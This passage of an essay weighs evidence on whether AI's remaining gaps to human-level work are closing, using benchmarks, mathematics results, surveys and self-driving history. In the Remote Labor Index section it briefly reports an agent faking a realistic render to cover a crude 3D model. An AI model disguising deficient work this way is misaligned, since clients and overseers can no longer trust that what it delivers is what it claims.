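| 4 | 1.25 | 8.6 | 10.7% |

After three years, developers have closed about half the gaps, but the closure rate has fallen from 27.5% a year to about 11% because most of the remaining gaps are hard to close. The rate has fallen even though research has not faltered and no individual gap has become harder to close. A forecast based on the first year's rate would predict about one remaining gap after ten years, but the true average is six.

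The example also shows why how long a gap has lasted matters. At the start, a randomly chosen gap has a 50% chance of being hard, but one still open after three years has an 87% chance. Alexander's record consists mostly of flaws that critics found soon after a model came out, so it is better evidence about new flaws than about those that researchers have been trying to fix for decades.

Faster research could close the gaps faster, especially if AI does more of the work. If the easy gaps keep closing at the same rate, the hard gaps would have to close at about 24% a year, nearly five times their original rate, for the overall rate to return to 27.5% in the fourth year. That is possible if the hard gaps mainly need a lot of research, but faster programming will help less if closing them takes years of experience in real workplaces or with physical robots.

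### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised early AI research, objected to treating each success as a step towards human-level AI. He called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that continuing from an early success will eventually lead to the goal.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, updated the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). People had described Deep Blue, the quiz-playing program Watson and GPT-3 each as a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell argued that narrow abilities don't lie on a single scale with general intelligence at the far end, and that AI lacks the common sense that general intelligence requires. She quoted Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress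 towards landing on the Moon.

The fallacy is a good reason not to conclude, from one fixed flaw, that the same method will reach human level. Dreyfus was largely right about the rule-based programs of his time, and later progress came mostly from a different method, neural networks. But this history also shows that a gap can close after one method fails. The argument that AI's flaws will be fixed requires only that some method work, not necessarily the current one.

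The comparison with the monkey also fits older AI better than today's. Deep Blue could only play chess, much as a monkey that climbs trees learns nothing about rockets. A single language model can now write programs, prove theorems and answer medical questions, so progress in language models is at least broader than Deep Blue's. That doesn't show that progress will continue to human level, but it makes the claim that it will less arbitrary.

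Dreyfus's examples also show the risk of tying a deep objection to a particular failure. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked him for claiming that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 table-tennis matches against people of varying skill, though it lost to all the advanced players.

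### What AI researchers think of scaling

Many people cite a survey in the AAAI report as evidence that current methods won't lead to AGI. In that survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The whole survey had 475 respondents, of whom about 67% worked mainly in universities, 19% did research in companies, and about 20% were students.

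Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* is not quite right to report the result as 76% of all 475 respondents, or as a judgement on large language models. Respondents could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. The question also covered all current approaches, not just language models. Respondents were therefore more sceptical than the article suggests, because someone could doubt language models but trust another existing method.

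The question was about whether scaling will lead to AGI, not when AGI will arrive. A respondent could think that scaling will fail but still forecast AGI by 2032, because they expect a new idea within five years. The answer also did not imply that AGI is impossible. The report's chapter on AI with a physical body finds no intrinsic obstacle so far to building machines that perform at human level or better.

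It is also unclear what counted as "scaling up current approaches". The survey came out in March 2025, just as developers were starting to use large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The advances since then could count as more scaling or as the new ideas respondents thought necessary.

Other answers suggest what respondents thought was missing. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% considered neural networks alone insufficient. According to AAAI, about 62% of those who answered on reasoning thought that symbolic techniques must make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. AI's recent proofs partly support this view, since a symbolic program checks every step, but a neural network found most of the ideas.

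Newer surveys have covered other questions. The LEAP panel of spring 2026 forecast when AGI will arrive but not which method will produce it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. The 76% figure therefore describes opinion no later than early 2025, and some respondents have probably changed their minds since.

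### Fixed eventually, or fixed by a given date

The claim that developers will fix a flaw is much weaker than the claim that they will fix it by 2030. Alexander's bet shows the difference. He first expected the problems with image generation to disappear after "a few months" of research, and three months into the bet he thought they had. The professional markers rejected this result, and the next model he judged good enough to win came in late 2024, about two and a half years after the bet began. Traders on a prediction market had given a 62% chance that the markers would declare him the winner by the end of 2023. Anyone who bet on that would have lost money, even if they were right that the problem could be solved.

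Each hard gap in the earlier example has a 5% chance of closing each year. That gives it a 92% chance of closing within 50 years but only a 14% chance within three, with a median wait of about 13 and a half years. A critic who says in 2026 that AI can't do the task and an enthusiast who says it will could both be right for more than a decade.

AI will reach human level only when the last necessary gap closes. If all ten hard gaps have to close, and each has an independent 5% chance of closing each year, the median wait is about 53 years. If the chance is 24%, the median is about ten years. Assuming independence probably makes both estimates too long, because one advance could close several gaps at once. For example, a reliable way for AI to learn on the job would probably also help it plan long projects and adapt to unfamiliar workplaces.

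## Whether the remaining gaps have closed steadily

Developers have closed some of AI's best-known gaps within two years of first measuring them, while others have stayed at least partly open for decades. The best models now do very well at unfamiliar puzzles, expert exam questions and original mathematics. They still make factual errors, show uneven judgement and learn little from experience after training. They also fail at most long office projects, and robots can do only a small part of the physical work people do.

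### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

In 2019 François Chollet argued that AI had become good at tasks it had practised but not at learning new ones. He designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure the difference. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one coloured grid changing into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the organisers tested the second version, ARC-AGI-2, on members of the public to make sure that ordinary people could do it. Between two and ten people tried each task, and each task in the final set was solved by at least two people.

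ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small computer games instead. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Most of the scores below come from the results page of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. Chollet and colleagues reported o3's score in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Mowshowitz's two reviews of the new models give the November scores on the standard setup, which is the same for every company. The adapted setup uses a developer's own software to manage what the model remembers.

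| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Best available | – | Under 1% | – |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
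| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC-AGI-2 went from almost unsolved to nearly solved in 14 months, and scores have risen only slightly since. ARC-AGI-3 took about half as long on the adapted setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's workings as logical rules in its own shorthand.

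Only the strongest models have closed this gap. In October 2026 a new model from Nvidia scored 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2, less than o3 scored 17 months earlier.

### Expert questions

Progress on exam questions has been smoother. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions. Experts with doctorates score 65% on them, and skilled non-experts score 34% even with access to the web. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities over past year* records 35% for Claude 2 in July 2023, 47% for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, 60% for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and 87% for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. The best models went from the level of a non-expert to well above that of an expert in two years, without any long pause.

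Humanity's Last Exam was an attempt to stay ahead of this trend. Specialists in many fields wrote and checked its 2,500 questions. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues published it in early 2025. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Part of the rise comes from easier conditions, because Fable could use tools, such as a web browser, and the early models could not. This gap is mostly closed, though the best model still gets about a quarter of the questions wrong.

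### Original mathematics

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions to *originate* anything". Critics have made similar objections ever since, and Turing included "do something really new" in his list of things people thought machines would never do. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of the objection, because their answers cannot have been in an AI's training data.

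In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about unit distances. The problem is to place a given number of points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives about one such pair per point. A large square grid with neighbouring points a fifth of a unit apart gives about six, since most points are exactly one unit from 12 others (because 3² + 4² = 5²). Finer grids do better still, but the number of pairs per point grows extremely slowly. Erdős believed that no arrangement could do much better than that, and the model found one that does.

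Two months later, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was found with Anthropic's model Fable. The conjecture concerns rules that move every point of a space to a new position using polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that if such a rule changes every small volume by the same nonzero factor, another polynomial rule can always undo it. Refuting this requires a rule that meets the condition but sends two different points to the same place, which no rule can undo. Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the example is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

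A third result concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing yes or no for each of many variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. With the best earlier methods, each added variable multiplied the work by about 1.3. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that a factor above 1 was unavoidable. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a method whose factor approaches 1 as the number of variables grows. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its method with no human input. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard, and those arguments can no longer rely on it.

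Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Mathematicians still choose most of the problems, but the claim that AI can't produce new mathematics is no longer plausible.

Scores on FrontierMath rose fairly steadily when measured by odds, the number of problems solved for each one failed, although the change looks sudden. The odds doubled about five times in the 13 months to the end of 2025 and four and a half times in the next nine months. The score of about 25% that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024, up from a previous best of 2%, doesn't fit this pattern, because it would put four of the first five doublings in a single month.

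### Why steady progress produces sudden jumps

Suppose a model's ability grows at a constant rate, so that its odds of solving any problem double every two months. The table shows this model on an easy, a medium and a hard test. At any time, its odds are 64 times lower on the medium test than on the easy one, and 64 times lower again on the hard one.

| Time | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
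|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 0.4% | 0.006% |
| 6 months | 67% | 3% | 0.05% |
| 12 months | 94% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 18 months | 99% | 67% | 3% |
| 24 months | 99.9% | 94% | 20% |
| 30 months | 100% | 99% | 67% |

Between months 12 and 18, the model's score nearly levelled off on the easy test, rose 47 points on the medium test, and barely changed on the hard test, even though its ability grew by the same amount on all three. A critic who watches only the hard test will see almost no change for a year and a half, then a jump from 3% to 67% in a year.

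Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* makes the related point that a test can distinguish between models only while their scores are in the middle of its range. Scores pass through the middle quickly, so no single test can show a long trend.

The example assumes that ability grows at a constant rate, which the scores alone cannot establish. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Measuring progress in odds is a convenient choice. Real ability might still grow in bursts, but the table shows that a burst in the scores is not enough to prove that ability did.

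### Factual errors and false confidence

Critics have complained since the first large language models that these models state falsehoods as confidently as facts. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, partly blamed tests that count only correct answers. Their test, which covers business, law, health, programming and other fields, adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining to answer. A perfect score is 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero.

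| Date | Best net score | Best share correct |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Slightly above 0 | – |
| April 2026 | 33 | 57% |
| Autumn 2026 | 67 | 79% |

Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, reported that even the best models were right only slightly more often than they were wrong. The improvement since then is probably larger than the table suggests. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version used in the last row, leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Developers also don't seem to have gained much by training on the public questions, since 86 models did almost equally well on the private ones.

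This gap is closing quickly, but models' false confidence is shrinking less evenly than their ignorance. Claude Fable 5.2, in the last row, got 79 of every 100 questions right and had a net score of 67, so it must have got about 12 wrong. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Google's Gemini 4 did so only 4% of the time. If Fable 5.2 had the same rate, its net score would be about 78.

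A low rate of wrong answers isn't impressive by itself, though, since a model can achieve it by declining to answer whenever it is unsure. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had a rate of 8%, the next lowest after Gemini 4's.

People also need facts that are newer than a model's training data. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots before the American midterm elections. In October, 14% of their answers about how and where to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

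Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit got similar results from the ordinary website. Claude did poorly even though the newest Claude model leads the test of factual knowledge. Voting rules vary by place and change between elections, so even a chatbot with a good memory for facts has to look up the rules and notice when a page is old.

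### Judgement without quick feedback

Some decisions can't be checked for months, such as which research direction to pursue or whether a new test will be useful. METR's November 2026 update included two such tasks: designing new tests of AI and scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring philosophical arguments is a good test of judgement because no experiment or calculation can settle whether an argument is sound. METR (2026) had already used a collection of rated arguments in September, in its pre-release testing of Claude Opus 5.5.

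The models fell short on both tasks, but they have improved. According to Newsroom America, models were "clearly below the bar" at designing tests a year earlier, and newer ones such as Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar". METR's staff still found none of the designs useful, though a design can presumably be competent without being worth using.

Two verdicts a year apart are too little evidence for a trend. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, since experts have to read every answer and may disagree. Forecasters could therefore take longer to notice rapid progress or a stall in judgement than in mathematics.

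### Learning after training

Learning from experience was another item on Turing's 1950 list. Neural networks learn during training, but they have more trouble learning afterward without losing old knowledge. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a network trained on new facts can abruptly forget the ones it learned before. Today's agents still rely on notes and the record of their current task instead of further training.

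ARC-AGI-3 shows how much this short-term memory matters. In July 2026 the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also cut off the oldest part of a game's record when the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the same model's score roughly tripled when the company kept the reasoning and summarised the old parts. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that it uses one setup without company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

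Both positions are reasonable, because ARC Prize wants to know what the model can do, while a customer cares about the whole product. The whole product matters more for a forecast of human-level AI, because an employer wouldn't care whether the memory was inside the model or in the software around it.

But these games are short, while a new employee learns over months. METR's earlier comparison of its own staff with outside contractors suggests that such experience is valuable, and AI performed more like the contractors. Better notes may eventually give an agent the same familiarity with a workplace, but progress on ARC-AGI-3 is little evidence that they will. This gap has the weakest record of improvement, partly because few tests measure it.

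### Long, messy office work

The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI can do projects that clients paid freelancers to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project on average. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a client would accept the AI's version.

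When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 later completed 4.2%, Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and, in mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, or 38 projects. Part of the rise came from the organisers giving the newer agents a full set of professional software and a second agent to criticise their work, and letting Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. More capable models have come out since, so the current figure is probably higher.

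The failures are often easy to miss. Asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and then used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of the room. A client would discover this only by opening the 3D model. The Center also built an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. Because the AI judge had been accurate on the older models used to calibrate it, relying on it would have made recent progress look much faster than it was.

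The agents' success rate was no lower on projects that take people longer. They couldn't do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing recorded music, but they finished in a few minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

AI companies' own records are similarly uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how its researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Even so, by August 2026 OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of their own, according to the company's *The work now within reach*.

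### Physical work and self-driving cars

In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests as well as adults, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This is still largely true. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that robots struggle in unstructured environments, which include most homes and building sites. It names self-driving cars as an exception, because companies have deployed them on a mass scale with promising early safety records.

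The cars took a long time to get there:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2004 | No vehicle finishes a desert race for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, an American military research agency |
| 2005 | Five vehicles finish the next race, over 132 miles |
| 2010 | Google reveals that its test cars have driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with people ready to take over |
| 2012 | Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicts that ordinary people will be able to use the cars within five years |
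| 2018 | An Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Arizona |
| 2020 | Waymo, Google's former car project, offers rides without a driver to the public in part of the Phoenix area |
| 2023 | California suspends the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars drags a pedestrian |
| 2026 | Stanford HAI describes deployment as mass-scale |

Engineers had a working prototype of a self-driving car by 2010 at the latest, but the public waited another ten years for driverless rides in one city and longer elsewhere. Most of the remaining work was on rare situations. Suppose a prototype can handle everything except 1,000 kinds of event, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, and meets each kind once in a million miles. It will fail about once every 1,000 miles. If engineers teach it to handle half of these events, it will still fail about every 2,000 miles. To reach 100,000 miles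 between failures, they have to teach it to handle 990 of the 1,000, and they get only one example of each per million miles driven.

Proving that the cars are safe takes even longer. American roads have about one death for every 80 million miles driven. A company that relied on deaths alone would need to cover 240 million miles without one to be 95% confident that its cars were safer than human drivers, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of doing the same. Five hundred cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would take almost ten years to drive that far. Companies can learn sooner from minor crashes and simulations, but a regulator has to trust that these predict serious crashes.

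Brin's forecast was wrong by only a few years for Phoenix and by much longer for most of the world. Forecasters could easily make the same mistake about an AI doctor or accountant that handles 95% of cases well, since the last few cases might take most of the development time. But self-driving cars did arrive, so people who concluded from the delays of the late 2010s that the problem was insoluble were also wrong.

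### What separates fast gaps from slow ones

Low scores can give a misleading impression of which gaps are slow. The next table measures progress by how often the odds of success doubled:

| Test | Scores | Period | Time for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% to 79% | 8 months | Less than 1 month |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% to 95.8% | 18 months | 1.9 months |
| FrontierMath | 2% to 94% | About 21 months | 2.2 months |
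| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% to 15.8% | About 8 months | 2.8 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% to 74.2% | 22 months | 4.4 months |

By this measure, AI has improved faster at freelance work than at expert questions. It still fails at most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, but its progress on them doesn't seem to have stalled. If its odds of completing a project kept doubling every 2.8 months, AI would complete half the projects by early 2027 and 90% by that autumn. This projection is very rough, because it is based on a short period in which the testing conditions also improved. The rates for different tests also aren't strictly comparable, because scores rise fastest on a test whose tasks are all about equally hard.

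The most popular explanation for why some gaps have closed faster than others is automatic checking. If a program can mark answers, a developer can let a model attempt a million problems and reward the correct attempts. An expert who needed an hour to mark each attempt would take 500 years of full-time work to mark a million. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can mark the answers. The pace probably also depends on how much data developers have and how much harm mistakes cause.

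| Gap | Automatic checking | Available data | Cost of a mistake | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | Plentiful | Very low | Fast |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | Yes | Easy to generate | Very low | Fast |
| Research judgement | No | Scarce | Months of wasted work | Hard to measure |
| Driving | Partly | Scarce for rare events | Deaths | Slow |
| Housework by robots | Partly | Scarce | Breakages and injuries | Slow |

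Robots have no training data comparable to the huge stock of text that language models learned from. A robot also has to practise in real time unless developers can simulate the task well, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of a language model at once.

Image generation doesn't fit the explanation. It improved enough for Alexander to win his bet within three years, though no program could reliably judge whether a picture matched its description. Developers had billions of captioned pictures, and a bad picture does almost no harm. Those two conditions can evidently be enough for rapid improvement.

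The agents that attempted the Remote Labor Index still couldn't transcribe music, which is harder to explain because the task meets all three conditions. A program can compare the written notes with a known score, many recordings have matching scores, and a wrong note does no harm. Inference code is also fairly easy to check, by running it and measuring its speed, but OpenAI's agents usually failed at the complex tasks.

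Perhaps developers haven't trained models much on music. Epoch AI suggests a similar explanation for WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, where it found no acceleration even though a program marks the answers. The test requires models to work without tools, and Epoch AI noted that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on this. The record is short, so Epoch AI could also have missed a real acceleration.

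The three conditions therefore seem to make fast progress possible without guaranteeing it, and what developers choose to work on also matters. But with four factors and only a handful of gaps, one can explain almost any result afterwards, so predictions would be a better test. If AI is bad at transcribing music because developers haven't put in the effort, it should become good at it soon after a leading developer decides to train for it. Housework should take much longer even with the same effort, because data would still be scarce and mistakes would still break things.

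### Whether a solved test means a closed gap

Chollet designed ARC-AGI-2 to measure how well AI handles new problems. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 solved 92.5% of its puzzles but only 7.8% of the games in ARC-AGI-3 on the standard setup. Changing the memory settings raised the ARC-AGI-3 score, but much of the difference arose because the model had to explore each game and work out its goal, which the older puzzles never required. Several cheaper models still have this gap. In October, a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

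The best models mastered most of the new test within months. Either at least some of the skill they showed on the older test was general, or developers had only taught them to pass that test and can now teach a new skill very quickly. The difference matters less for a forecast if developers can keep doing this for every skill a job requires, but it matters a great deal if they must first build a test for each skill, because nobody has tests for most of what people do at work.

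Even tests of real work leave much of it out. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect AI systems that do better on these tests to be more useful, but point out that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. An agent that scored 100% would still not have automated a freelance designer's job, which also involves finding clients, working out what they want and dealing with them when they change their minds.

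Mathematics is different because a proof of an open problem is finished work, so it shows that AI has closed the gap in proving theorems in a way that no exam score could. Mathematicians also have to choose which theorems are worth proving, which depends on the kind of judgement that METR found hard to measure.
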